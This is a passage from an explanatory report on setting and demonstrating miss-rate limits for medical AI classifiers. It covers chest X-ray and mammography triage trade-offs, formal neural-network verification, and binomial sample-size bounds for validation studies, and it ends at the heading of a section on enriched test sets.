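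Unlike the 5% limit, net benefit also changes with prevalence. If 20% of patients had cancer instead of 1%, the strict setting would have the highest net benefit even at an exchange rate of 49, because there would be more cancers to find and fewer healthy people to alarm.

A specification can require both a limit on misses and a positive net benefit at an agreed exchange rate. The miss limit protects patients with the dangerous finding, and the net benefit requirement protects everyone else from a classifier that meets the limit by flagging almost everyone. In the table, only the middle setting satisfies both at a rate of 49. If no setting satisfies both, the classifier isn't good enough for that use.

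### The price of clearing normal chest X-rays

The best evidence on how a very low miss limit affects false alarms comes from software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Nash and colleagues write that studies have achieved sensitivities above 99%, but with specificities of only 28% to 67%. At 28%, a radiologist would still have to read nearly three quarters of the normal X-rays.

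The 28% comes from the earlier Danish study, which covered 1,529 patients. Three chest radiologists set the reference standard. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%) and 616 of the 617 with critical findings, but it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones. Because most of these hospital patients had some abnormality, those 120 made up 7.8% of all X-rays.

The 67% has weaker support. The other study that Nash and colleagues cite for the range is *Real-World evaluation of an AI triaging system for chest X-rays* (Sridharan, Seah Xin Hui and colleagues, 2024), from Singapore. It reports that the software recognised 89% of normal X-rays and held back 93% of the others (its sensitivity). *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) lists the same study with a sensitivity of 97.6% and a specificity of 69.1%.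 Neither sensitivity is above 99%.

Comparing different studies doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold, because the software and patients also differ. The later Danish study avoids this problem by applying several thresholds to the same 1,961 X-rays, of which 1,231 had notable findings and 730 did not. The numbers of misses in the table are calculated from the published sensitivities. The specificity in the first row comes from Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication.

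| Sensitivity | X-rays with findings missed | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Extra X-rays to read per miss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.4% | 57 | 461 (63.2%) | |
| 98.0% | 25 | 385 (52.7%) | 2.4 |
| 99.0% | 12 | 344 (47.1%) | 3.2 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 179 (24.5%) | 15 |

Avoiding each further miss takes more extra readings than avoiding the one before. Even so, 15 extra readings seem worthwhile to catch a finding that could be a tumour, so weighing the extra work against the benefit may favour a strict limit here. But the software would then save radiologists little work. At a sensitivity of 99.9% it would take about 9% of X-rays off their list, compared with 26% at 95.4%, and the hospital would still have to pay for it and monitor it.

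Avoiding the last few misses can cause many more false alarms than this. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, tested another product on 522 X-rays from an English NHS trust, 64 of them abnormal. Most of the research team worked for the manufacturer. At the preset threshold of 0.5, the software missed two abnormal X-rays and had a specificity of 75.6%. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would have caught both but reduced specificity to 52.0%, adding 108 false alarms. One of the two patients turned out to have cancer and the other had a normal CT scan, so detecting one more cancer would have required 108 extra readings. A newer version of the software detected the cancer when the team ran it on that image, but this does not show how many false alarms it would raise on the other X-rays.

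The Dutch study *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of threshold matters. It analysed 1,670 X-rays from two hospitals. At the manufacturer's recommended threshold, the software cleared as normal 442 of 479 normal X-rays, but also 28 of the 520 with urgent or critical findings. At a more cautious threshold, it cleared 254 normal X-rays and four urgent ones, including one that showed a mass near the root of the lung. The more cautious threshold reduced radiologists' workload by 15% instead of 36%. The recommended threshold was designed for finding abnormalities, so a hospital that used it to clear normal X-rays would have missed seven times as many urgent findings as with the cautious one.

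*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tradeoff in the largest of these tests to run alongside routine NHS care. The software ran at five NHS sites for a year without affecting care, and assessed 63,083 X-rays with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 35%. Experts reviewed the cases in which the software and the radiologists' reports disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses. That is 0.05% of all the X-rays, which is the rate Storey and colleagues give, but 0.25%, or one in 400, of the 12,422 that the software classified as normal. Neither figure includes findings that the software and the radiologist both overlooked.

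These trade-offs do not carry over from one hospital to another. Across the 11 studies that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed, sensitivity ranged from 66.7% to 99.9% and specificity from 28% to 100%. In an Indian study by Subramanian and colleagues, the software cleared 99.8% of about a million X-rays and had an NPV of 99.9%, but it missed a third of the abnormal ones. Differences in patients and in what counts as "normal" explain part of the spread. Nash and colleagues point out that a normal X-ray for a healthy young adult may differ from one for an older person with chronic lung disease, and that researchers have not agreed on a definition.

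### A lower AUC but more women cleared

A hospital that wants a strict limit may choose the wrong product if it compares products by the usual summary figure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC averages over all such pairs, it can hide how a product performs among the lowest scores, where software rules patients out.

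Suppose a classifier scores 99 of 100 cancers above every healthy case and the remaining cancer below every healthy case. Its AUC is 0.99, but it cannot clear anyone without missing that cancer. A second classifier scores half of the healthy cases below every cancer and ranks the other half no better than chance. Its AUC is 0.75, yet it can clear half of the healthy cases without missing a cancer.

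*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a milder reversal in two FDA-cleared mammography systems. In its method, Safety-Aware ROC (SA-ROC), clinicians choose a minimum NPV for ruling patients out and a minimum positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) for ruling them in. A program then tries every score as a cut-off and finds the widest range of low scores that meets the first target and the widest range of high scores that meets the second. The mammography software acts alone in those two ranges, and a radiologist reviews everything in the "gray zone" between them.

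The team used SA-ROC to compare two systems on 1,000 screening mammograms, 400 with cancer and 600 without. The first system had an AUC of 0.928 and the second 0.882. When the targets allowed no errors, the first system ruled out cancer in 167 women and the second in 290. At targets below 95%, the first system's gray zone shrank faster, so which system is better depends on how strict a target the hospital sets.

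The reversal may not occur with other mammograms. With no misses allowed, each system's cut-off depends on its lowest-scoring cancer, so a single unusual image could account for much of the gap. Kim and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data and estimated that the difference of 123 women lies between 87 and 150. But resampling the same 400 cancers cannot produce a score below the lowest already there. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that cut-offs this strict depend on very few cases and may be unstable in ways that resampling does not capture.

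Zero misses among 290 women is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true cancer rate of about 1% among the women cleared. At that rate, a sample of 290 would contain no cancers about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that the team fixed the cut-off in advance, but it chose the cut-off on the same mammograms by requiring zero misses. The absence of misses is therefore not independent evidence of safety. A fair test would apply the cut-off to new cases or use a method that sets a threshold with a statistical guarantee.

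The 1% also applies to a sample in which 40% of the women had cancer. At a screening prevalence of 0.6%, the same performance would mean about one missed cancer per 10,000 women cleared, if the scores were distributed the same way.

SA-ROC can also derive the cut-offs from the values clinicians assign to each outcome, including review by a radiologist. When Kim and colleagues specified that missing a cancer was unacceptable, the best policy for the system with the higher AUC was to rule out nobody.

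### Who should choose the number

Under ISO 14971 the manufacturer sets the acceptable level of risk, but it has an interest in a limit that its product already meets. A hospital with a long backlog has an interest in clearing as many patients as possible. Clinicians know more about the consequences of a miss, though some may also be protecting their own work. Leaving the choice to any one of these groups would be unwise.

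Nash and colleagues propose a group that includes radiologists, radiographers, manufacturers, regulators, patients and the doctors who request X-rays. Kim and colleagues want experts to agree on benchmark safety levels, because products are hard to compare if every hospital picks its own. Sebin and Karaman Sebin argue that thresholds should reflect local conditions. These proposals are compatible if a national body sets the highest acceptable miss rate and each hospital may choose a lower one that its staff can cope with. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also ask for thresholds to be fixed in advance, so that a team can't look at its results and then choose a limit the software met.

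Patients belong in the group because they bear the consequences of both misses and false alarms, and how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss is a value judgement. The available evidence suggests they would hold software to a higher standard than people. In *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI. They saw human error as understandable, but most expected technology in healthcare to make no mistakes. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

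Healthcare staff may also want AI to make fewer errors than humans. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, surveyed a Copenhagen radiology department after new software misclassified its first patient. The 44 people in the analysis, who included secretaries as well as radiologists, would accept errors in 6.8% of knee osteoarthritis reports from AI and 11.3% from humans. In an earlier test, the software's error rate was 13% and human readers' rates were 10% to 14%, so neither would reliably have met the standard for AI. Outside medicine, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* reports a survey of 3,086 people in Germany about algorithms used for credit scoring and predicting reoffending. Respondents underestimated how many errors the algorithms made, and would accept even fewer than they estimated.

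Such surveys are a poor basis for a numerical limit. Lenskjold and colleagues asked how often a reader may make mistakes, without separating misses from false alarms or mentioning that reducing one usually increases the other. It would be more useful to ask how many women should be called back for needless tests to find one more cancer. The answers would give the acceptable trade-off directly, although they would probably vary widely between people.

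There is still a good argument for holding software to a stricter standard. Two of the Swedish women observed that a radiologist who has a bad day misses a few cancers, whereas flawed software could repeat the same mistake everywhere. Even if both have the same average miss rate, the software is more likely to miss a very large number of cancers at once. A margin of safety is a sensible response, but it gives radiologists more X-rays to read. On the Danish X-rays, raising the sensitivity from 95.4%, where the software's critical misses matched the radiologists', to 99.9% would have sent them another 282 unremarkable X-rays.

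## Properties proved for every input in a set

The skin cancer specification limits how often the classifier misses cancers across a population. Mathematical proofs about neural networks usually concern pointwise properties, which must hold for every input in a defined set. For example, a proof might establish that a classifier that flags a particular photograph of a melanoma will still flag it after any brightness change of up to 2%. This proof has no margin of error, but it covers only that photograph and its altered versions.

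### From local robustness to a one-sided property

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define the verification problem as deciding whether

$$\forall x: \; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

The property holds if, for every input $x$ that satisfies the condition $P$, the output of the network $f$ satisfies the condition $Q$. A single input that satisfies $P$ but whose output violates $Q$ is a counterexample and refutes the property.

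The property that researchers study most is local robustness. Let $x$ be an image that the classifier correctly labels $y$, and let $S(x)$ be a set of permitted altered versions of it. The classifier is locally robust at $x$ if

$$\forall x' \in S(x): \; \text{label}(x') = y$$

Usually $S(x)$ contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. The pixels can change independently, so this change is called pixel noise.

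Local robustness is stricter than patient safety requires, because it also forbids changes between two labels that both lead to a referral. The dangerous change is from suspicious to benign. For a malignant image $x$ that the classifier correctly flags, with score $s$ and decision threshold $t$, the one-sided property is

$$\forall x' \in S(x): \; s(x') \ge t$$

Local robustness at a malignant image implies the one-sided property, but not the reverse, so a verifier may be able to prove the one-sided property for more images. If the classifier chooses the label with the highest score, a violation is an altered image on which some benign label scores at least as high as every malignant one. Like a miss limit, the one-sided property must be paired with a minimum specificity.

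Most verifiers accept properties in a language called VNN-LIB. They search for violations, so the file describes a counterexample rather than the desired behaviour. Suppose an image has only two pixels, both with value 0.5. Each may change by up to 0.1, and the decision threshold is 0.15. The file is then:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
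(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (>= X_1 0.4))
(assert (<= X_1 0.6))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.15))
```

`X_0` and `X_1` are the pixels and `Y_0` is the score. If no image satisfies every line at once, the property holds. The last line counts a score of exactly 0.15 as a violation, which is slightly stricter than necessary. Each pixel needs two bounds, so a 28×28 greyscale image needs 1,568. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB, which makes it hard for people to check.

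### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose the classifier for these two-pixel images has two hidden neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and calculates its score as follows:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2$$

Like most neurons in image classifiers, these two replace negative values with zero. The original image, with both pixels at 0.5, is malignant. Its score is 0.5, so the classifier flags it.

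The verifier first propagates the range of pixel values through the network. Both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so $h_1$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.2. Subtracting the highest $h_2$ from the lowest $h_1$ gives a lower bound of 0 on the score, which is below the threshold. This doesn't refute the property, because no single image produces both extremes.

The verifier can then split the problem into two cases:

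- If $x_1 \le x_2$, then $h_2$ is zero and the score is $2x_1 - x_2$, which is at least 0.2.
- If $x_1 > x_2$, then $h_2$ is $x_1 - x_2$ and the score simplifies to $x_1$, which is at least 0.4.

Both minimums are above 0.15, so the verifier has proved that no permitted change makes the classifier clear this image. If each pixel could change by 0.12 instead of 0.1, the property would be false, because pixel values of 0.38 and 0.62 give a score of 0.14. The verifier would return the image with those values as a counterexample.

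The third possible outcome is "unknown", which means the verifier ran out of time or could not find tight enough bounds. Each neuron that could be either zero or positive doubles the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce more than a billion. Leading verifiers therefore try to find better bounds before they split the problem into cases. The tool α,β-CROWN bounds each uncertain neuron with sloping lines instead of constants. In the example, $h_2$ is never above $0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.1$. Substituting this bound into the score gives a minimum of 0.2 without any splitting.

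### Networks that verifiers can handle

Verification teams compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks with a few hundred to 138 million parameters. The largest network was also in the previous year's competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The table shows some of the 2026 results for α,β-CROWN, which won in both years.

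| Network | Inputs | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16, full-size photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
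| Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every task for VGG16, though some of them allowed only a single pixel to change. It failed on more than a third of the tasks for vision transformers, a type of network common in current image models. These transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters, and each colour value could change by only 1/255 of its range. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed the tasks for the transformers and the small photographs and left out the easiest ones, so the tool would have solved a larger share of images that had not been filtered this way.

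Mammograms are much larger than any image for which the table shows a proof. They can have more than ten million pixels, compared with 150,528 input values for VGG16. The table lists six counterexamples and no proofs for its one network with more than a million inputs.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this can reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network design that its developer trained for two noise levels, using small photographs of ten kinds of object. When trained for noise of up to 2/255, the network classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and the verifier proved robustness for 66.0% of all images. When trained for noise of up to 8/255, those figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A cancer classifier that lost accuracy this way might miss more cancers in unaltered images in exchange for provable stability on altered ones.

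Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition penalised the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, for 94 incorrect or unsupported answers, and α,β-CROWN for one. The second-placed tool, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, received no penalties. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, but almost none of these tasks had a known counterexample that could expose a false proof, and ACT received 10 penalties on other tasks. The organisers eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

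Even a correct proof may not apply to the software that a hospital runs. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) note that verification tools usually use exact real numbers, whereas networks calculate with rounded ones, and that developers often normalise images before passing them to the network. If normalising stretches the contrast of each photograph, a 2% change at the camera may become a larger change at the network's input, and a proof that covers only input changes of up to 2% would not apply to it.

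### Evidence from medical images

Researchers have published little on the formal verification of medical image classifiers. The most direct evidence comes from *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, by DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam of Vanderbilt University. They trained two small networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, on chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia, and another such pair on skin images covering seven diagnoses. All images were reduced to 28×28 pixels. The X-ray networks were both about 83% accurate, and the skin networks were 69% and 71% accurate.

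The researchers compared pixel noise with brightness shifts, which add the same amount to every pixel and imitate differences in exposure or scanner calibration. For each combination of network and alteration, they chose 20 correctly classified images and ran two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Marabou, on each. They report that 416 of the 640 runs proved robustness, 145 found a counterexample and 79 ended as unknown, but the totals in their chart comparing the two verifiers are 406, 160 and 74.

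The table shows how many of the 40 runs in each combination proved robustness. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not test.

| | Noise 1/255 | Noise 3/255 | Noise 5/255 | Brightness 5/255 | Brightness 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, fully connected | 40 | 34 | – | 34 | 30 |
| X-ray, convolutional | 40 | 38 | – | 31 | 6 |
| Skin, fully connected | – | 38 | 34 | 33 | 26 |
| Skin, convolutional | – | 20 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

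DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures than pixel noise, but most of the brightness shifts they tested were larger than the noise. Pixel noise of up to 5/255 includes brightness shifts of up to 5/255, so a network that withstands the noise must also withstand the shifts. In the two-neuron example, noise of 0.12 can make the classifier clear the image, but a brightness shift must exceed 0.35 to do so.

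Noise and brightness can therefore be compared fairly only at equal perturbation size, and the study used equal sizes only for the skin images, at 5/255. For one network, the verifiers proved robustness to noise in 34 runs and to brightness in 33. For the other, they proved robustness to noise in 4 runs and to brightness in 8. If the images were the same, a verifier must have failed to decide at least one brightness run for the first network, because brightness cannot be the harder test to pass.

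For the convolutional X-ray network, only six of 40 runs produced a proof of robustness to uniform brightness changes of up to 10/255, or about 4% of the full range. This is still worrying, and a hospital would want to know it before changing its X-ray equipment. The study did not separate changes in classification from pneumonia to normal, which could cause missed cases, from changes from normal to pneumonia.

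In the same study, Marabou left 71 cases undecided within its two-minute limit. α,β-CROWN resolved 68 of them, proving robustness in six and finding counterexamples in 62, so a team should not treat "unknown" as a pass.

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, studied larger networks by asking an easier question. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the classifier still gives the correct label after a random change:

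$$R(x) = P_{\delta}\big(\text{label}(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is a change drawn at random from a chosen distribution, such as a range of blurs. Researchers can estimate this probability by sampling, which works for a network of any size but proves nothing about unsampled changes. In the two-neuron example with noise of up to 0.12, about one permitted image in 2,300 is a counterexample. The probabilistic robustness is therefore about 99.96%, and a test of 1,000 random images would find no failure about 65% of the time.

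The team tested two standard networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on images of colorectal tissue with nine possible labels. ResNet-18 was 90.7% accurate on unaltered images, but its probabilistic robustness was 63% and 77% for the two directions of brightness change and only 40% for motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on unaltered images but not consistently more robust. These failures are more informative about clinical use than failures under pixel noise, because blurred images occur in practice. But the percentages depend on the severity of each corruption, and a hospital whose images are rarely blurred would see far fewer errors.

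For larger medical networks, researchers have so far relied on sampling rather than proof. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification tool that can analyse large networks for outlining the lungs on X-rays, but only in a probabilistic mode. In a demonstration on an object detector, this mode guaranteed with 99.9% confidence that the network's output would lie within the calculated range for at least 99.9% of randomly drawn inputs. Some inputs may still produce outputs outside that range, so a dangerous alteration could still exist.

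### No formula for a malignant image

Proving that a classifier flags every melanoma would require writing the input condition $P(x)$ as "x is an image of a melanoma", and nobody knows how to express that as a condition on pixels. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the inputs a network will receive in use rarely have a precise mathematical definition. Researchers therefore substitute small regions around known examples. The resulting proofs do not establish a limit on missed cancers, and faster computers and better verifiers will not change that.

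Verification checks whether a property holds for every input, so a single missed melanoma would refute the property that a classifier detects all melanomas. A 3% limit on the miss rate allows some misses. Checking that limit requires knowing how often each kind of melanoma occurs among patients, which even a perfect description of malignant images would not provide.

Another network can supply the missing description. Ladner and colleagues describe competition tasks in which one network generates images from a few numbers and a second network analyses them. A verifier checks the two networks together for every permitted setting of those numbers. A medical version might generate melanomas from numbers for size, colour and lighting, and a verifier might prove that the classifier flags them all. But the proof would cover only melanomas that the generator can produce. A generator trained mostly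 on dark lesions might never produce a melanoma without pigment, and the proof would not reveal that such cases were missing.

Proofs around known images do not cover most future patients. Suppose a test set contains 100 melanomas. The classifier flags 95 of them, and a verifier proves the one-sided property for 80 of those at a noise level of 5/255. These proofs cover the next patient's melanoma only if every pixel of the new photograph differs from the corresponding pixel in one of the 80 images by at most 5/255, or about 2% of the pixel range. This will almost never happen with a different person's skin. Even a second photograph of the same lesion will usually differ by more than this if the camera has moved slightly.

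The 80 proofs also do not cover the five melanomas the classifier missed, because the one-sided property applies only to images it flags. A classifier could be provably stable on every melanoma it detects and still miss half of all melanomas.

The 80% still measures the share of melanomas in the sample that the classifier flags and provably continues to flag under any permitted change. If the sample represents future patients, a team can use it to estimate how often the classifier would detect a melanoma despite the worst permitted noise. This estimate has sampling error, like any other estimate of sensitivity, although each of the 80 proofs is exact.

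A proof of robustness applies only to the network that was tested. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a network to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. The copies were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. At one noise level, a verifier proved robustness for an average of 54% of images, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across the copies. A manufacturer that retrains its classifier therefore has to repeat the proofs, even if accuracy has not changed.

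Le and Cao also found that choosing the best copy on one set of images may not help on another. They compared each network's results on two sets of 50 images. The two results were strongly correlated for handwritten digits, but the correlation was as low as 0.31 for photographs of frost on Mars. They tested only ten networks of one design on each task, so medical classifiers may vary more or less than these networks did.

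### Where a proof is more useful than a test

A proof covers every image in its set, which can be far more than anyone could test. If each pixel of a 28×28 image can stay the same or move up or down by one step, there are $3^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{374}$. A verifier can sometimes prove in seconds that none of them causes a dangerous change in the classifier's output.

This makes proofs a good way to check stability when engineers can describe the variation exactly. If measurements show that a hospital's scanners differ in brightness by up to 3%, a manufacturer can check whether any shift in that range would make the classifier miss a cancer it flags in the original image. A counterexample gives the engineers a specific altered image to investigate, while a proof rules out brightness shifts in that range as a cause of failure for the original image. The engineers would still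 need to describe and check blur, rotation and other differences separately.

Tumlin and colleagues apply the same approach to changes to the network itself. Manufacturers often store a network's parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. For 69 of 100 images, their tool proved that rounding one layer of a digit classifier to roughly 8-bit precision could not change the label, while an earlier method proved this for 13.

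Proofs can cover much more when the classifier uses a patient record with only a few entries. A team can specify an age between 40 and 90 and a blood marker between 0 and 100. The input condition then includes every record the software will accept, not just records similar to those of known patients. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 186 tasks for the aircraft network with five inputs. One of its properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A medical equivalent might be that a prostate cancer model must not clear any man whose blood marker is above a stated level.

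Another useful requirement is monotonicity, which means that raising a risk factor never lowers the predicted risk when everything else stays the same:

$$\forall x, x': \; x'_k \ge x_k \ \text{and} \ x'_j = x_j \ \text{for all} \ j \ne k \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') \ge f(x)$$

Here $x_k$ is the risk factor and the $x_j$ are the other entries. The property compares two runs of the same network, which VNN-LIB could not express directly until version 2.0, released in 2026. That year's competition included 50 monotonicity tasks for aircraft networks, and four tools found a counterexample to every one. Networks that perform well can evidently still violate simple rules, though the competition had no medical example.

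Verifiers can also check whether a classifier depends on information it should ignore. Tumlin and colleagues tested two small networks on US census records and changed only a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex. The verifier proved that the prediction stayed the same for 89% of records with one network and 87% with the other, in less than a second per record. When the other entries could also change by up to 0.10, the proved shares fell to 22% and 27%.

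Clinicians still have to decide whether such rules are medically correct. Requiring predicted risk to rise with a blood marker is sensible if the marker indicates disease. The same rule for body weight could be harmful because being severely underweight is also dangerous. A model that assigned the lowest risk to severely underweight patients would still pass verification.

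## Showing from test cases that a limit is met

Evidence that a classifier meets a limit on missed cancers has to come from patients whose diagnosis is known, because proofs about altered images cannot establish it. In the simplest kind of test, the team fixes the model and the threshold, runs the classifier once on cases it has never seen, and counts the misses. Suppose the limit is 5% and the classifier finds all 30 cancers in the test. A classifier that misses 5% of cancers would also find all 30 about 21% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the miss rate is below 5%.

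### The exact binomial bound

Let $m$ be the true miss rate and $n$ the number of cancers in the test. If the classifier misses each cancer independently with probability $m$, the probability of $x$ or fewer misses is

$$P(K \le x) = \sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} m^k (1-m)^{n-k}$$

This probability falls as $m$ rises. The upper confidence bound $U$ is the miss rate at which it equals a chosen value $\delta$, usually 5%. If the true miss rate were above $U$, a result this good would occur with probability less than $\delta$. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, describes as by far the most widely used exact method.

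With no misses, only the first term of the sum remains:

$$(1-U)^n = \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad U = 1-\delta^{1/n}$$

For 30 cancers, $U$ is 9.5%. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) likewise point out that catching 30 out of 30 dangerous situations does not prove that a driver warning system's miss rate is below 5%. They instead use the 30 cases to set the threshold, which gives a different kind of guarantee.

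Solving for $n$ gives the number of cancers a test must include. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on software that detects AI-written text, derives a figure of 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. The table shows how many positive cases a test needs for 95% confidence.

| Misses allowed | 5% limit | 1% limit | 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
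| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 7,752 |

The 95% means that a classifier that exceeds the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a passing classifier meets the limit may differ from 95%, because it also depends on how many bad classifiers companies submit.

Approximate formulas need fewer cases but give a weaker guarantee. The Wald interval shrinks to zero width when there are no misses, so detecting ten cancers out of ten would give a lower bound of 100% on sensitivity. The Wilson interval is much better, but it would accept 52 cancers without a miss as evidence that a 5% limit is met, and a classifier that misses 5% would pass that test 6.9% of the time. The one-sided bound of 95.5% for DERM's 58 melanomas in Birmingham is a Wilson bound. It meets a 95% requirement, but the exact bound of 94.97% does not.

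### Failing a good classifier

Small tests fail many classifiers that are good enough. With 59 cancers and no misses allowed, a classifier with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% takes 234 cancers, with up to six misses allowed.

The number of critical cases a test needs depends heavily on how sensitive the team expects the classifier to be. *KinyaMed* (2026) calculates this number for showing a sensitivity of at least 91%, using two-sided 95% intervals and an 80% chance of success. The test needs 145 critical cases if the true sensitivity is 97%, 365 if it is 95%, and 1,535 if it is 93%. A team that plans for 97% when the true sensitivity is 93% will have collected less than a tenth of the cases it needed.

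### From cancers to patients

Only patients with the finding count towards $n$. At a prevalence of 1%, a study must recruit about 100 people for each cancer:

| Positive cases | People to recruit at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5,900 |
| 93 | 9,300 |
| 234 | 23,400 |
| 299 | 29,900 |
| 2,995 | 299,500 |

These figures are averages, so a study of 5,900 people has nearly an even chance of finding fewer than 59 cancers. A 90% chance of finding at least 59 would require about 6,900 people.

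*What is the significance of a new breast mass*, a study of women aged 40 or over, plans for 73 cancers in a clinic where 20% of patients have cancer. Dividing 73 by 20% gives a sample of 365 women. The Wald formula gives 73 as the number of cancers needed to estimate a sensitivity of 95% to within five percentage points. But to show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 95%, the assessment would have to detect all 73 cancers.

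Even a large study can contain too few positive cases. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested software on 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Doctors judged that 165 of the messages described a hazard. The most sensitive single tool caught 160 of them, or 97%, but it also flagged 91% of the harmless messages. With five misses, at least 208 positive cases are needed to show that a tool meets a 5% limit on missed hazards, so 165 were too few.

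A team may keep recruiting until it has found its 59th cancer, but it must not let the misses determine when it stops. Suppose it tests 59 cases, sees one miss, adds 34 more cases and accepts the classifier if there are no further misses. Under this procedure, a classifier that misses 5% of cancers would pass about 7.5% of the time, even though a final count of one miss in 93 appears to pass. A team that wants to check results along the way needs a sequential method designed for this.

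### Misses among the cleared

The exact bound works for any proportion, so a reader has to check which proportion a study has limited. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) tested mammography software on 4,797 screening cases, 119 of them with cancer. At its stricter setting, the software cleared 19.7% of the cases. The study reports with 99% confidence that at most 0.70% of those cleared had cancer, which is a limit on one minus the NPV. The figures also imply that the software missed one of the 119 cancers, which supports a 95% upper bound of about 3.9% on the miss rate.

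The two proportions can differ much more than this. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), Syed and Yasaei limited the share of genuine alarms among the silenced heart alarms. With that limit set at 10%, the software silenced 690 of 4,323 genuine alarms, a miss rate of 16%, so anyone who mistook the limit for a miss rate would have badly underestimated the danger.

### Several categories

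A specification with separate limits for five categories needs at least 59 cases of each. It needs more if the manufacturer is allowed to advertise whichever categories pass, because a classifier that misses 5% in every category would pass at least one of the five tests by chance about 22% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted 5% error among the categories. With five categories, each test must reach 99% confidence, which raises the number of cases required without a miss from 59 to 90, because $0.95^{90}$ is just under 0.01. The total for all five rises from 295 to 450. The number per category grows slowly as categories are added, and ten categories would need 104 cases each. The correction also applies when a program searches many candidate settings. For the 885 settings that Syed and Yasaei tried, the requirement would be 191 cases.

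A classifier that must pass in every category needs no correction for multiple tests. The FDA explains in draft guidance on drug trials with several endpoints that when every test must be passed, there is only one way to succeed, so extra tests create no extra chances of a false success. Bibiza‐Freiwald, Vach and Zapf (2025), in *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort*, apply the same rule to diagnostic tests that must meet minimums for both sensitivity and specificity. However, each added test makes a good product more likely to fail. In the FDA's example, a product with an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests has a 64% chance of passing both. With five such tests, the chance of passing all of them would be 33%.

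### Enriched test sets
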